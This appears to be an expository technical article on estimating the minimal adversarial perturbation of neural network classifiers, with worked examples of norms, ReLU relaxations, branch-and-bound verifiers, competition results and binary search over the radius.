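# Estimating minimal adversarial perturbations with verifiers and binary search

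## The distance from an input to the decision boundary

A minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier give a different answer. Its size is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer switches, and researchers use it to measure how much disturbance a model tolerates on that input. For most neural networks, no formula gives this distance. One way to estimate it is with a robustness verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change up to a chosen size alters the answer. Running the verifier at sizes chosen by binary search narrows down the distance. The same quantity comes up in counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, which describe a small change that would have led to a different outcome.

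### Classifiers, labels and adversarial examples

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input and assigns it one label from a fixed set. In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits used in much of this research, each image consists of 784 grey values and the labels are the digits 0 to 9. A neural network classifier computes a score for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. The true label is the digit the writer wrote. If the predicted label differs from the true label, the classifier has already made a mistake on the unaltered image.

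*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a network labels "whale" beside a slightly altered copy that the same network labels "turtle". The altered copy is an adversarial example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, defines an adversarial example for an input x with true label y as a point x + δ that the classifier labels as something other than y, where the change δ has size at most ε. Whether a misclassified point counts as an adversarial example therefore depends on ε and on how size is measured. The change need not come from an attacker. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) lists sensor noise and uncleaned data among the ordinary causes.

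Authors disagree about which label the prediction for an adversarial example must differ from. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare it with the original prediction, while Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compare it with the true label. The two conventions differ only for misclassified inputs, where the true-label convention puts the nearest adversarial example at distance zero because the unaltered input already qualifies. The predicted-label convention is more convenient for measuring distance to a boundary because it doesn't require the true label.

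Neither convention requires the new label to be wrong. A large enough change to a picture of a 3 makes it a picture of an 8, and a classifier that then outputs "8" is correct. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) addresses this by introducing a second, "ground truth" classifier that is right by definition. When both classifiers are linear, adversarial examples exist if the input lies farther from the ground truth's boundary than from the boundary of the classifier under test. In practice nobody has the ground truth as a function, so researchers keep ε small and assume that the true label does not change.

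The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines it as the points where two labels tie for the highest score. With only two labels, the sign of the difference between their scores determines the predicted label, and the boundary lies where that difference is zero.

### Measuring the change

A change δ to an input is a list of numbers, one per coordinate, and a norm turns the list into a single size. Three norms dominate the literature:

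- L1 adds up the absolute values of the changes.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares.
- L∞ takes the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

The change (0.3, −0.4) has size 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞. The ball of radius ε around an input is the set of inputs within distance ε of it under the chosen norm. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc, the L∞ ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes, and the L1 ball is a square rotated 45 degrees from the axes.

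L∞ is the usual choice in verification work, partly because Tjeng and colleagues can write the L∞ ball as a pair of linear inequalities per coordinate, which suits the solvers they use. But it models human vision poorly. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that changing the top left pixel by ε and changing every pixel by ε are equally large in L∞, although no viewer would see them as equally large. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, call the right choice of metric a difficult question and use L1 and L∞ for consistency with earlier work.

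With a norm fixed, the minimal adversarial distance can be defined. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call a classifier robust at an input x and radius ε if every point in the ball has the same predicted label as x. The minimal adversarial distance, written ε*, is then

ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : the classifier is not robust at x and ε }.

"Inf" stands for infimum, the greatest number that no member of the set falls below. A minimum might not exist. If inputs exactly on the boundary keep the original label, adversarial examples exist at distances arbitrarily close to ε* but not at ε* itself, so none is closest. The infimum is the same whether or not inputs on the boundary keep the original label.

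Bastani and colleagues call this distance "pointwise robustness", and Tjeng and colleagues call it "minimum adversarial distortion". *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) calls it "critical ε" and defines it instead as the size of the largest change that provably cannot cause a misclassification. In theory, this size differs only by a vanishing amount from that of the smallest change that can cause one.

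The distance ε* defined so far is untargeted, because any change of label counts. A targeted distance is the distance to the nearest input that the network gives one particular label, such as the distance from an image of a 3 to the nearest input that the network classifies as an 8. An image with ten possible labels has nine targeted distances, and the untargeted distance is the smallest of them. Carlini and colleagues used targeted distances in their experiments, running nine searches for each of ten images.

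### Why one fixed radius is not enough

Many studies report robust accuracy instead of distances. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within a radius chosen in advance. Each input either passes or fails, so at a radius of 0.012, an image whose label first flips at 0.013 counts the same as one whose label first flips at 0.2.

Bosman and colleagues add that choosing the radius requires knowing how much disturbance the application has to tolerate, which the person choosing may not know. In their measurements, the choice of radius changed which of two networks appeared more robust. They estimated ε* in L∞ for twelve MNIST networks, using at most 100 correctly classified training images per network. At the widely used radius of 0.012, a network named "net" had a robust accuracy of 100% and another, "relu_4_1024", had 93%. At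 radius 0.04, "net" had 49% and "relu_4_1024" had 66%.

If ε* is known for every input, robust accuracy at any radius is the share of inputs whose ε* is larger than that radius. The distances can't be recovered from robust accuracy at one radius, because a test at 0.012 that gives 93% shows only whether each image's ε* is above 0.012. Bastani and colleagues therefore build two statistics from the distances. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with ε* at or below a threshold, and adversarial severity is the average ε* among those inputs. Severity can distinguish two networks that fail equally often when one fails close to the threshold and the other fails after almost no change to the input.

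### The linear case

For a linear classifier, ε* can be calculated in one line of arithmetic. A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each coordinate of x by a weight, adds the products and adds a constant to get a score s(x) = w·x + b. The sign of the score determines the label. The boundary is flat, a line when there are two coordinates and a hyperplane when there are more.

A change δ shifts the score by w·δ, so reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −s(x). Hölder's inequality limits how far a change of given size can shift the score: |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖q × ‖δ‖p, where the q-norm is the "dual" of the p-norm, meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1. The dual of L∞ is L1, the dual of L1 is L∞, and L2 is its own dual. Any δ that reaches the boundary must therefore have size at least |s(x)| / ‖w‖q. Some δ always attains equality, which gives

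ε* = |s(x)| / ‖w‖q.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) give this proof in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the result for every p ≥ 1.

Take weights (3, −1) and an input with score 2. The distance depends on the norm:

| Norm of the change | Dual norm of (3, −1) | ε* | Nearest change |
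|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (−0.5, +0.5) |
| L2 | √10 ≈ 3.162 | 2/3.162 ≈ 0.632 | (−0.6, +0.2) |
| L1 | 3 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | (−0.667, 0) |

Each of these changes lowers the score by exactly 2. The L∞ solution moves both coordinates by the full amount allowed, the L1 solution changes only the coordinate with the heavier weight, and the L2 solution moves perpendicular to the boundary. The distance depends on the norm, so a radius reported without its norm is nearly meaningless. For any classifier, the L∞ distance is at most the L2 distance, which is at most the L1 distance, because the three norms of any single change follow the same order.

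The gap widens with the number of coordinates. Lecture notes from MIT illustrate this by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts a linear score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Suppose an image classifier has 784 weights, each of magnitude 0.1, and the score is again 2. The L1 norm of the weights is 78.4, so the L∞ distance is about 0.026, roughly a fortieth of the range from black to white. The L1 distance is 20, equivalent to moving twenty pixels across that entire range. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* names high dimension as a potential cause of adversarial examples because many individually negligible changes add up.

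With more than two labels, the distance to each rival label is the predicted label's lead over it divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors, and the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of these. The nearest rival need not be the one with the second-highest score. If label A leads B by 2 and the weight difference has dual norm 4, B is 0.5 away; if A leads C by 3 and the dual norm is 10, C is only 0.3 away. To save time, Bastani and colleagues search only towards the label with the second-highest score, which would overstate the distance in a case like this one.

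### An example network

A neural network bends the boundary. The following example network is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden units of the most common kind, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

m = 1.2 − h1 − h2

The predicted label is A when the margin m is positive and B otherwise. At the original input, (0, 0), both units output zero and the margin is 1.2, so the label is A.

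The value of ε* in L∞ depends on how large h1 + h2 can get when neither coordinate moves by more than ε. If both units are active, the sum is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1, which is at most 2ε. If only one is active, the sum is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2ε. If neither is active, the sum is zero. The point (ε, 0) attains 2ε, so the lowest margin in the ball is 1.2 − 2ε. This is positive for ε below 0.6 and reaches zero at 0.6, where the label becomes B, so ε* = 0.6.

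In L∞, many points attain the minimal distance. At any point (0.6, t) with |t| ≤ 0.6, the units output 0.6 + t and 0.6 − t, the margin is zero and the label is B. These points all lie exactly 0.6 from the original input, so a whole edge of the square ball touches the boundary. In L2 and L1 the distance is also 0.6, but only (0.6, 0) attains it. If the network gave ties to A instead of B, none of these points would change the label, but ε* would still be 0.6 because every larger ball would contain a point labelled B.

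### Why larger networks have no such formula

The hand calculation split the plane according to which units were active. Croce and colleagues describe ReLU networks in general the same way. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of the input space, bounded by flat faces, on which the network is exactly linear. The linear formula applies inside a region, but its answer is certain to be the true distance only if it is no larger than the distance to the region's edge, because different weights apply beyond the edge.

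In the example network, the input (0.5, 0) has both units active and a margin of 0.2. The local weights are (−2, 0), so the formula gives an L∞ distance of 0.2/2 = 0.1. This is exact because the region's nearest edge is farther away, at 0.25. At (−1, 0), both units are inactive and the margin is a constant 1.2. The local weights are zero, so the formula gives no finite distance. The region's edge is 0.5 away, so ε* is at least 0.5. Its actual value is 1.1, reached at the point (0.1, 1.1), which has label B and lies in a region where only h1 is active. The original input (0, 0) lies on the edge between regions, a case that Croce and colleagues set aside because almost no inputs fall there.

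Two hidden units give four patterns to check. N units can give up to 2^N, and no known method avoids this growth in every case. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) cite earlier proofs that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. This rules out an efficient exact algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Weng, Zhang and colleagues also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on the L1 distance within a factor of 0.99 ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, that factor is about 9.

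These are worst-case results, and the exact distance can be much easier to compute for particular networks. Croce and colleagues trained networks to have large linear regions around the training points, and could then compute the exact distance for up to 99% of test inputs, depending on the dataset. For an ordinary network, the practical approach is to find lower and upper bounds on ε*.

The upper bound comes from an attack, a heuristic search for an input with a different label. DeepFool, for example, treats the network as linear around the current point, steps to where this approximation puts the boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that the procedure is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. Still, any label-changing input at distance d shows that ε* is at most d. If an attack finds no such input, that does not prove that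 none exists. Carlini and colleagues attribute the shortfalls they observed to gradient descent, the step-by-step downhill search inside the attack, which can settle in a local minimum. At (−1, 0) in the example network, the margin is flat, so a gradient method has no direction to follow, regardless of what lies 1.1 away.

The lower bound needs a proof that covers every point in a ball, including points that no attack has tried. Suppose an attack on the example network at (0, 0) returns (0.7, 0.1). The units output 0.8 and 0.6, the margin is −0.2 and the label is B, so ε* is at most 0.7. Within radius 0.5, h1 + h2 cannot exceed 1.0, so the margin is at least 0.2 and ε* is at least 0.5.

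## What a robustness verifier proves

The lower bound of 0.5 for the example network came from an argument that covered every point in a ball at once. A robustness verifier searches for such an argument automatically, given a network, an input and a radius.

### The query and its three answers

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define a verification query by a set of inputs and a set of undesired outputs. The verifier must determine whether any input in the first set produces an output in the second. For robustness, the input set is the ball, and an output is undesired if some other label scores at least as high as the original one. Tjeng and colleagues also exclude points of the ball that aren't valid images, such as those with a pixel darker than black.

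*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) states the same question as a minimisation. For each rival label, the margin is the original label's score minus the rival's. If the lowest margin in the ball is positive for every rival, the network is robust at that radius. The example network has only one rival label, so there is only one minimum to find, which the hand calculation put at 1.2 − 2ε.

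A verifier gives one of three answers:

- **Robust**, or UNSAT for "unsatisfiable": no input in the ball changes the label.
- **Counterexample**, or SAT: the verifier returns a particular input in the ball that has a different label.
- **Unknown**: the verifier has established neither. A timeout counts as unknown.

The names SAT and UNSAT can seem the wrong way round because they refer to the conditions that define a counterexample. SAT is the undesirable result, since it means that a counterexample exists.

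Anyone can check a counterexample by measuring its distance from the original input and running the network on it once. A "robust" answer is usually harder to check, so the user has to trust the verifier. The rules of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, reflect this difference. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run the network on it. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list requiring a proof with each UNSAT ("robust") answer as a longer-term goal.

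### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it answers "robust" only when no input in the ball changes the label. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is unsound. It samples points from the input region, searches outwards from the most promising ones, and answers UNSAT, meaning that no violation exists, if the range of outputs it has computed excludes one. That range may be too narrow because sampling can miss the extremes. SobolBox's own description calls its UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound". On one set of 21 queries about image generators, the organisers penalised two of its answers.

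A sound method doesn't guarantee a sound program, because code has bugs and computers round numbers. The winner of the 2026 competition received one penalty, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where attacks rarely find them.

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves robustness or returns a real counterexample. An incomplete verifier leaves some queries undecided however long it runs. In practice every verifier has a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that a longer limit lets it decide more queries.

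Papers define "complete" differently. The definition above matches the description of the verifier PyRAT reproduced in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), which requires a true or false result, given enough time. In *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead call an algorithm complete if every violation it reports is real. By that definition, a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be complete. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use "sound" to mean that either definite answer is correct when given, and "complete" to mean that some sequence of the method's steps always leads to a definite answer.

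### Why the problem is NP-complete

The "complete" in "NP-complete" is unrelated to all of these. A problem is in NP if every "yes" instance has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Here "yes" means a counterexample exists.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use the phases of the ReLUs, meaning which units are active and which are inactive, as the certificate. Once the phases are fixed, the network is linear. Checking whether some input in the ball is consistent with those phases and produces an undesired output is then a linear program, a problem with linear constraints and a linear objective, which can be solved in polynomial time. The only hard part is choosing the phases. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, trying every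 combination also takes polynomial time.

The proof that the problem is hard comes from Katz and colleagues, who translate the 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. In the translation, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. These inputs fill an L∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point whose coordinates are all 0.5. The network then needs three components:

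- Negation is 1 − x.
- A clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The output adds up the clauses. With n clauses, it reaches n only if every clause is true.

A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output reaches n would quickly solve any 3-SAT problem, which nobody knows how to do.

The translation also has to rule out inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false, and Sälzer and Lange point out that the original version doesn't. It computes max(0, c − x) + max(0, x − 1 + c) for a small constant c and accepts any result from 0 to c. With c = 0.1, the input 0.5 gives 0 and is accepted. If the result has to equal c exactly, only 0 and 1 are accepted. After repairing the proof, Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

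Current verifiers can still solve some problems built from 3-SAT formulas. In the 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 problems built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. The formulas were translated into ReLU networks in much this way.

Verification time can rise steeply with the radius. Katz and colleagues tested a network with 300 ReLUs from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. For one input, proving robustness took 6 seconds at radius 0.01, 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, at 0.1. In a larger ball, more ReLUs can switch phase, so the verifier has more combinations to rule out.

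### Interval bounds

The cheapest method replaces every number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it. In the example network at (0, 0), each coordinate lies between −ε and ε. The sum x1 + x2 therefore lies between −2ε and 2ε, and so does the difference x1 − x2. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2ε. Subtracting both upper limits from 1.2 gives

m ≥ 1.2 − 4ε,

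which is positive for ε below 0.3. Interval bounds thus certify radii up to half the true distance of 0.6.

The interval bound loses precision when the two units are combined. h1 reaches 2ε only at the input (ε, ε), and h2 reaches 2ε only at (ε, −ε). No input does both, but the intervals don't capture how the units depend on each other. This happens even where the network is exactly linear. At (0.5, 0), both units stay active for any radius below 0.25. The true distance is 0.1, but the interval bound of 0.2 − 4ε certifies only radii below 0.05. In deeper networks, loose intervals in one layer produce looser ones in the next.

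Intervals are still useful for sorting the ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues call a unit stably active if its input cannot be negative anywhere in the ball, stably inactive if its input cannot be positive, and unstable otherwise. A stable unit is linear throughout the ball, so only the unstable ones make the problem hard.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose an undecided ReLU has an input z between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. On a graph, its output h = max(0, z) follows a bent line, flat from l to 0 and rising from 0 to u. The triangle relaxation lets the point (z, h) lie anywhere in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, give the relaxation, which amounts to three linear inequalities:

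h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Relaxing every undecided ReLU in this way makes minimising the margin a linear program. The triangle contains every input-output pair of the real unit and some that the unit cannot produce, so the computed minimum may be too low but never too high. If it is positive, the network is robust.

In the example, l = −2ε and u = 2ε, and the third inequality simplifies to h ≤ z/2 + ε. Adding it up for the two units gives

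h1 + h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 2ε = x1 + 2ε ≤ 3ε,

so m ≥ 1.2 − 3ε, which certifies radii below 0.4. The improvement over intervals comes from x2, which cancels because the bounds are still expressed in terms of the inputs.

This calculation put a straight line above each ReLU and substituted backwards until only the inputs remained, so it didn't need a linear programming solver. Verifiers such as CROWN do the same in large networks, with one line above and one below each ReLU. In the example, the lower line doesn't matter because the margin only falls as h1 and h2 rise. In general, its slope affects the result, and a refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to make the final bound as high as possible.

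At radius 0.5 the triangle bound is −0.3, which neither proves robustness nor shows that a counterexample exists. The relaxed program reaches that value at the input (0.5, 0) by setting both h1 and h2 to 0.75. In the real network both units output 0.5 there, so the margin is 0.2 and the label is still A. A verifier can check this by running the network on that input. At radius 0.7, the same check on the corresponding input, (0.7, 0), gives a margin of −0.2, so that input is a real counterexample.

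Salman and colleagues show that the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU. They also prove that methods that relax each layer separately share a limit, whether they solve the linear program directly or through its dual. On the example network, that limit is 0.4. Certifying anything between 0.4 and 0.6 requires either relaxing several units jointly or splitting the problem into cases.

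### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each undecided ReLU a variable a that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is inactive, with four constraints:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. If a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The encoding therefore reproduces the ReLU exactly, and a solver that finishes gives the true minimum of the margin. A program that minimises the distance itself can use the same constraints.

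If a may be any number between 0 and 1, the constraints describe the triangle again. In the example at radius 0.5, the minimum margin under this relaxation is −0.3, with both a-variables at 0.75. Requiring each a to be 0 or 1 raises the minimum to 0.2, which proves robustness. At radius ε the minimum is 1.2 − 2ε, so the encoding certifies every radius below 0.6.

The limits l and u have a large effect on the solving time. Tjeng and colleagues measured this on an MNIST classifier at an L∞ radius of 0.1. With limits computed for the ball being checked, the solver took 0.08 seconds per image on average and explored about two nodes of its search tree. With limits computed for all possible images, it took 56 seconds and explored about 650 nodes.

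Tighter limits also take time to compute. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and solve linear programs only for the units that intervals leave undecided. When they used linear programs from the start, the average total time per image rose from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. With these time-saving steps, their verifier handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

### Branch and bound

Mixed-integer solvers use branch and bound, and most current verifiers implement a version of it specialised for neural networks. The verifier first quickly computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU, splits the query into two parts, one with the unit active and one with it inactive, and bounds each part separately. A part with a positive bound is finished, and a real counterexample ends the whole search. Otherwise, the verifier splits the part again.

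For the example network at radius 0.5, with triangle bounds, the search goes as follows:

1. With no phases fixed, the bound is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3. The verifier splits on h1.
2. With h1 inactive, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1.0. The bound is 0.2, and this part is finished.
3. With h1 active, h1 equals x1 + x2 and the triangle allows h2 up to (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5. At (0.5, 0.5) the two add up to 1.5, so the bound is still −0.3. The verifier splits on h2.
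4. With both active, the sum is 2·x1, which is at most 1.0. The bound is 0.2.
5. With h1 active and h2 inactive, the sum is x1 + x2, again at most 1.0. The bound is 0.2.

Every part now has a positive bound, so the answer is "robust". The search finished three parts rather than four, one for each combination of phases, because one bound ruled out two combinations at once. At any radius ε, the finished parts have bounds of at least 1.2 − 2ε, so the method certifies every radius below 0.6. At 0.6 it finds a counterexample such as (0.6, 0).

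In the worst case the search still visits every combination of phases, but good bounds end most branches early. Reluplex, the verifier of Katz and colleagues, delays splitting by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input. It tries to repair these inconsistencies and splits on a unit only when repair fails. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, but the number of nested splits stayed well below that.

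Some verifiers split the ball instead of the phases when the network has few inputs. Cutting the example's square into quarters and applying interval bounds to each gives m ≥ 1.2 − 3ε, which is as good as the triangle relaxation's bound. For an MNIST image, cutting the ball once per pixel would produce 2^784 pieces.

### What current verifiers can handle

The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won the competition in 2025 and 2026. It combines CROWN-style linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, and uses the mixed-integer encoding for smaller networks. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. In 2026, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 points in the main track, ahead of Vibecheck (2,279), PyRAT (1,814) and NeuralSAT (1,726). Vibecheck is a new verifier that its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent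 Claude Code.

The results that Ladner and colleagues report cover networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 79% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89% |
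| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table was among the easiest for α,β-CROWN, partly because some of its queries let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, but their queries let every pixel change, and transformers contain nonlinear operations other than ReLUs. The ACAS Xu queries once took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query.

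These percentages don't estimate how often a verifier succeeds on an ordinary image, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the easy cases. For CIFAR-100, they dropped the images that plain CROWN could certify. SuperSimple, a baseline verifier that runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting, found 33 counterexamples there and proved no images robust. α,β-CROWN also found 33 counterexamples but proved 127 images robust, so on these networks its heavier computation helped with the proofs and a simple attack was enough for the counterexamples.

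Filtering a benchmark can also hide verifiers' errors. The vision transformer benchmark's designers excluded images on which a strong attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT, a verifier that came tenth overall in the competition, answered "robust" to all 200 of the benchmark's queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This score could reflect a better method or a fault that went undetected because nobody had a counterexample. ACT incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks.

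How a network was trained also affects whether a verifier can verify it. Adversarial training trains a network on the outputs of attacks. This makes attacks less successful, but De Palma writes that verifiers fail to certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time. Certified training includes bounds like those a verifier computes in the training objective. It produces networks that are easier to verify but usually less accurate on unaltered images.

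Verification can run out of time even on these networks. One of the 2026 benchmarks came from six image classifiers built with certified training. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (about 5%) timed out, and the share reached 14% for the worst network. That network was a wider version of another in the set, and it was more accurate than the narrower one on unaltered CIFAR-10 images (85.4% against 83.5%). α,β-CROWN certified fewer of its images (60.3% against 66.0%), but the timeouts alone could account for the difference.

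## Searching over the radius

A verifier checks robustness at one radius at a time. If it proves robustness, the result also holds for every smaller radius, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. If it finds a counterexample, robustness fails at every radius from the counterexample's distance upwards. Binary search uses these results to tighten the lower and upper bounds on ε*.

The search uses only the verifier's answers, so it works with any verifier, an observation that Bosman and colleagues credit to Tjeng and colleagues. It also works for classifiers other than neural networks. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019), which studies decision trees, points out that the search makes finding the exact distance about as hard as answering the yes-or-no question.

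### The algorithm

The search maintains a bracket, an interval whose lower end is a radius already proved robust and whose upper end is the distance to a known counterexample. It stops when the bracket's width reaches a precision chosen by the user.

1. Set the lower end to 0 and the upper end to the distance of some input that the network labels differently. Store that input.
2. If the bracket is no wider than the precision, stop.
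3. Otherwise, ask the verifier about the radius halfway between the two ends.
4. If the answer is "robust", move the lower end up to that radius. If the answer is a counterexample, store it in place of the old one and move the upper end down to its distance from the original input. Go back to step 2.

The search returns the two ends of the bracket and the stored input. The lower end is a proven bound if the verifier is sound. The upper end holds even if the verifier is unsound, because the user can check the stored input directly. That input is also nearly the closest possible one, because its distance exceeds ε* by at most the width of the bracket.

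Published versions of the search return different parts of this result. Carlini and colleagues wanted adversarial examples of provably near-minimal size, so they return the upper end and the input. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) wanted a score for how far to trust a prediction, so they return only the lower end in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*. Elsaleh and colleagues return both ends. All three searches stop at a precision of 0.001.

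This precision can be finer than the data's. An ordinary colour image stores each pixel value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so radii of 0.004 and 0.005 allow the same stored images. Bosman and colleagues therefore tried only multiples of 1/255 for their colour datasets.

### Where the search starts

The lower end can always start at 0, because the ball of radius 0 contains only the original input. The upper end requires an input with a different label. This can be another image from the dataset, but such an image is usually far from the original.

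An attack normally finds a much closer adversarial input. Carlini and colleagues start from the result of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradient descent to look for a small change that produces a chosen label. They want the starting input to be as close as possible to the original because each call to their verifier, Reluplex, takes a lot of computation, and a narrower bracket needs fewer calls.

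Without an attack, the search can find a bracket by doubling the radius. Starting from 0.1 on the example network, the verifier would return "robust" at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and a counterexample at 0.8, which gives the bracket [0.4, 0.8]. If the first guess already has a counterexample, the search halves the radius until the verifier returns "robust". Salman and colleagues describe a search that doubles after a "robust" answer and halves otherwise. Doubling and halving alone can only locate ε* to within a factor of two, so the search must switch to bisection once it has one answer of each kind. An advantage of doubling is that it never tries a radius more than twice ε*, unless the first guess was too large.

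Some searches start from a large fixed radius. Liu and colleagues use 0.256 and don't check that a counterexample exists there. If ε* were 0.4, the verifier would return "robust" at every radius tested, and the lower end would rise to just below 0.256. The result would be a correct lower bound, but it would look like a close estimate, and the output wouldn't show that the search had reached its upper limit. Bosman and colleagues set their upper limit at 0.4 for MNIST so that every image would have a counterexample below it.

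### How many calls it takes

Each call at least halves the bracket. If the starting width is W, the width after n calls is at most W/2ⁿ. The search stops once this is no larger than the precision δ, which requires 2ⁿ ≥ W/δ. The number of calls is therefore at most

⌈log₂(W/δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

The number of calls grows slowly as δ shrinks. Halving δ adds one call, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about ten. The number of calls doesn't depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels, although these largely determine how long each call takes. Liu and colleagues use W = 0.256 and δ = 0.001, so W/δ = 256 and the search takes eight calls. Their complete verifier took 11 seconds per call on average for a network of only about 100 neurons, so one image took about a minute and a half.

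By the same formula, the search needs fewer calls when it starts from a smaller distance. On the ordinary MNIST network of Carlini and colleagues, the attack's adversarial examples were at an average L∞ distance of 0.063. Starting from there, it takes six calls to reach a precision of 0.001, compared with ten when starting from 1, the full range from black to white. In L1, the average starting distance was 7.551, which takes thirteen calls. Carlini and colleagues say their L1 searches were slower partly because of these extra calls and partly because their encoding of the L1 norm adds a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels, which makes every call harder.

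Elsaleh and colleagues move the upper end of the bracket to the counterexample's actual distance, which can save further calls. Suppose the bracket is [0.5, 1] and the verifier, run at radius 0.75, returns an input at distance 0.62. The bracket shrinks to [0.5, 0.62], which is less than half as wide as [0.5, 0.75]. The saving depends on which counterexample the verifier returns. A verifier that minimises the margin tends to return an input near the edge of the ball, where the margin is lowest. In the example network, the lowest margin within 0.75 occurs only at points with x1 = 0.75, which are exactly 0.75 away, so moving the upper end this way would save no calls with such a verifier.

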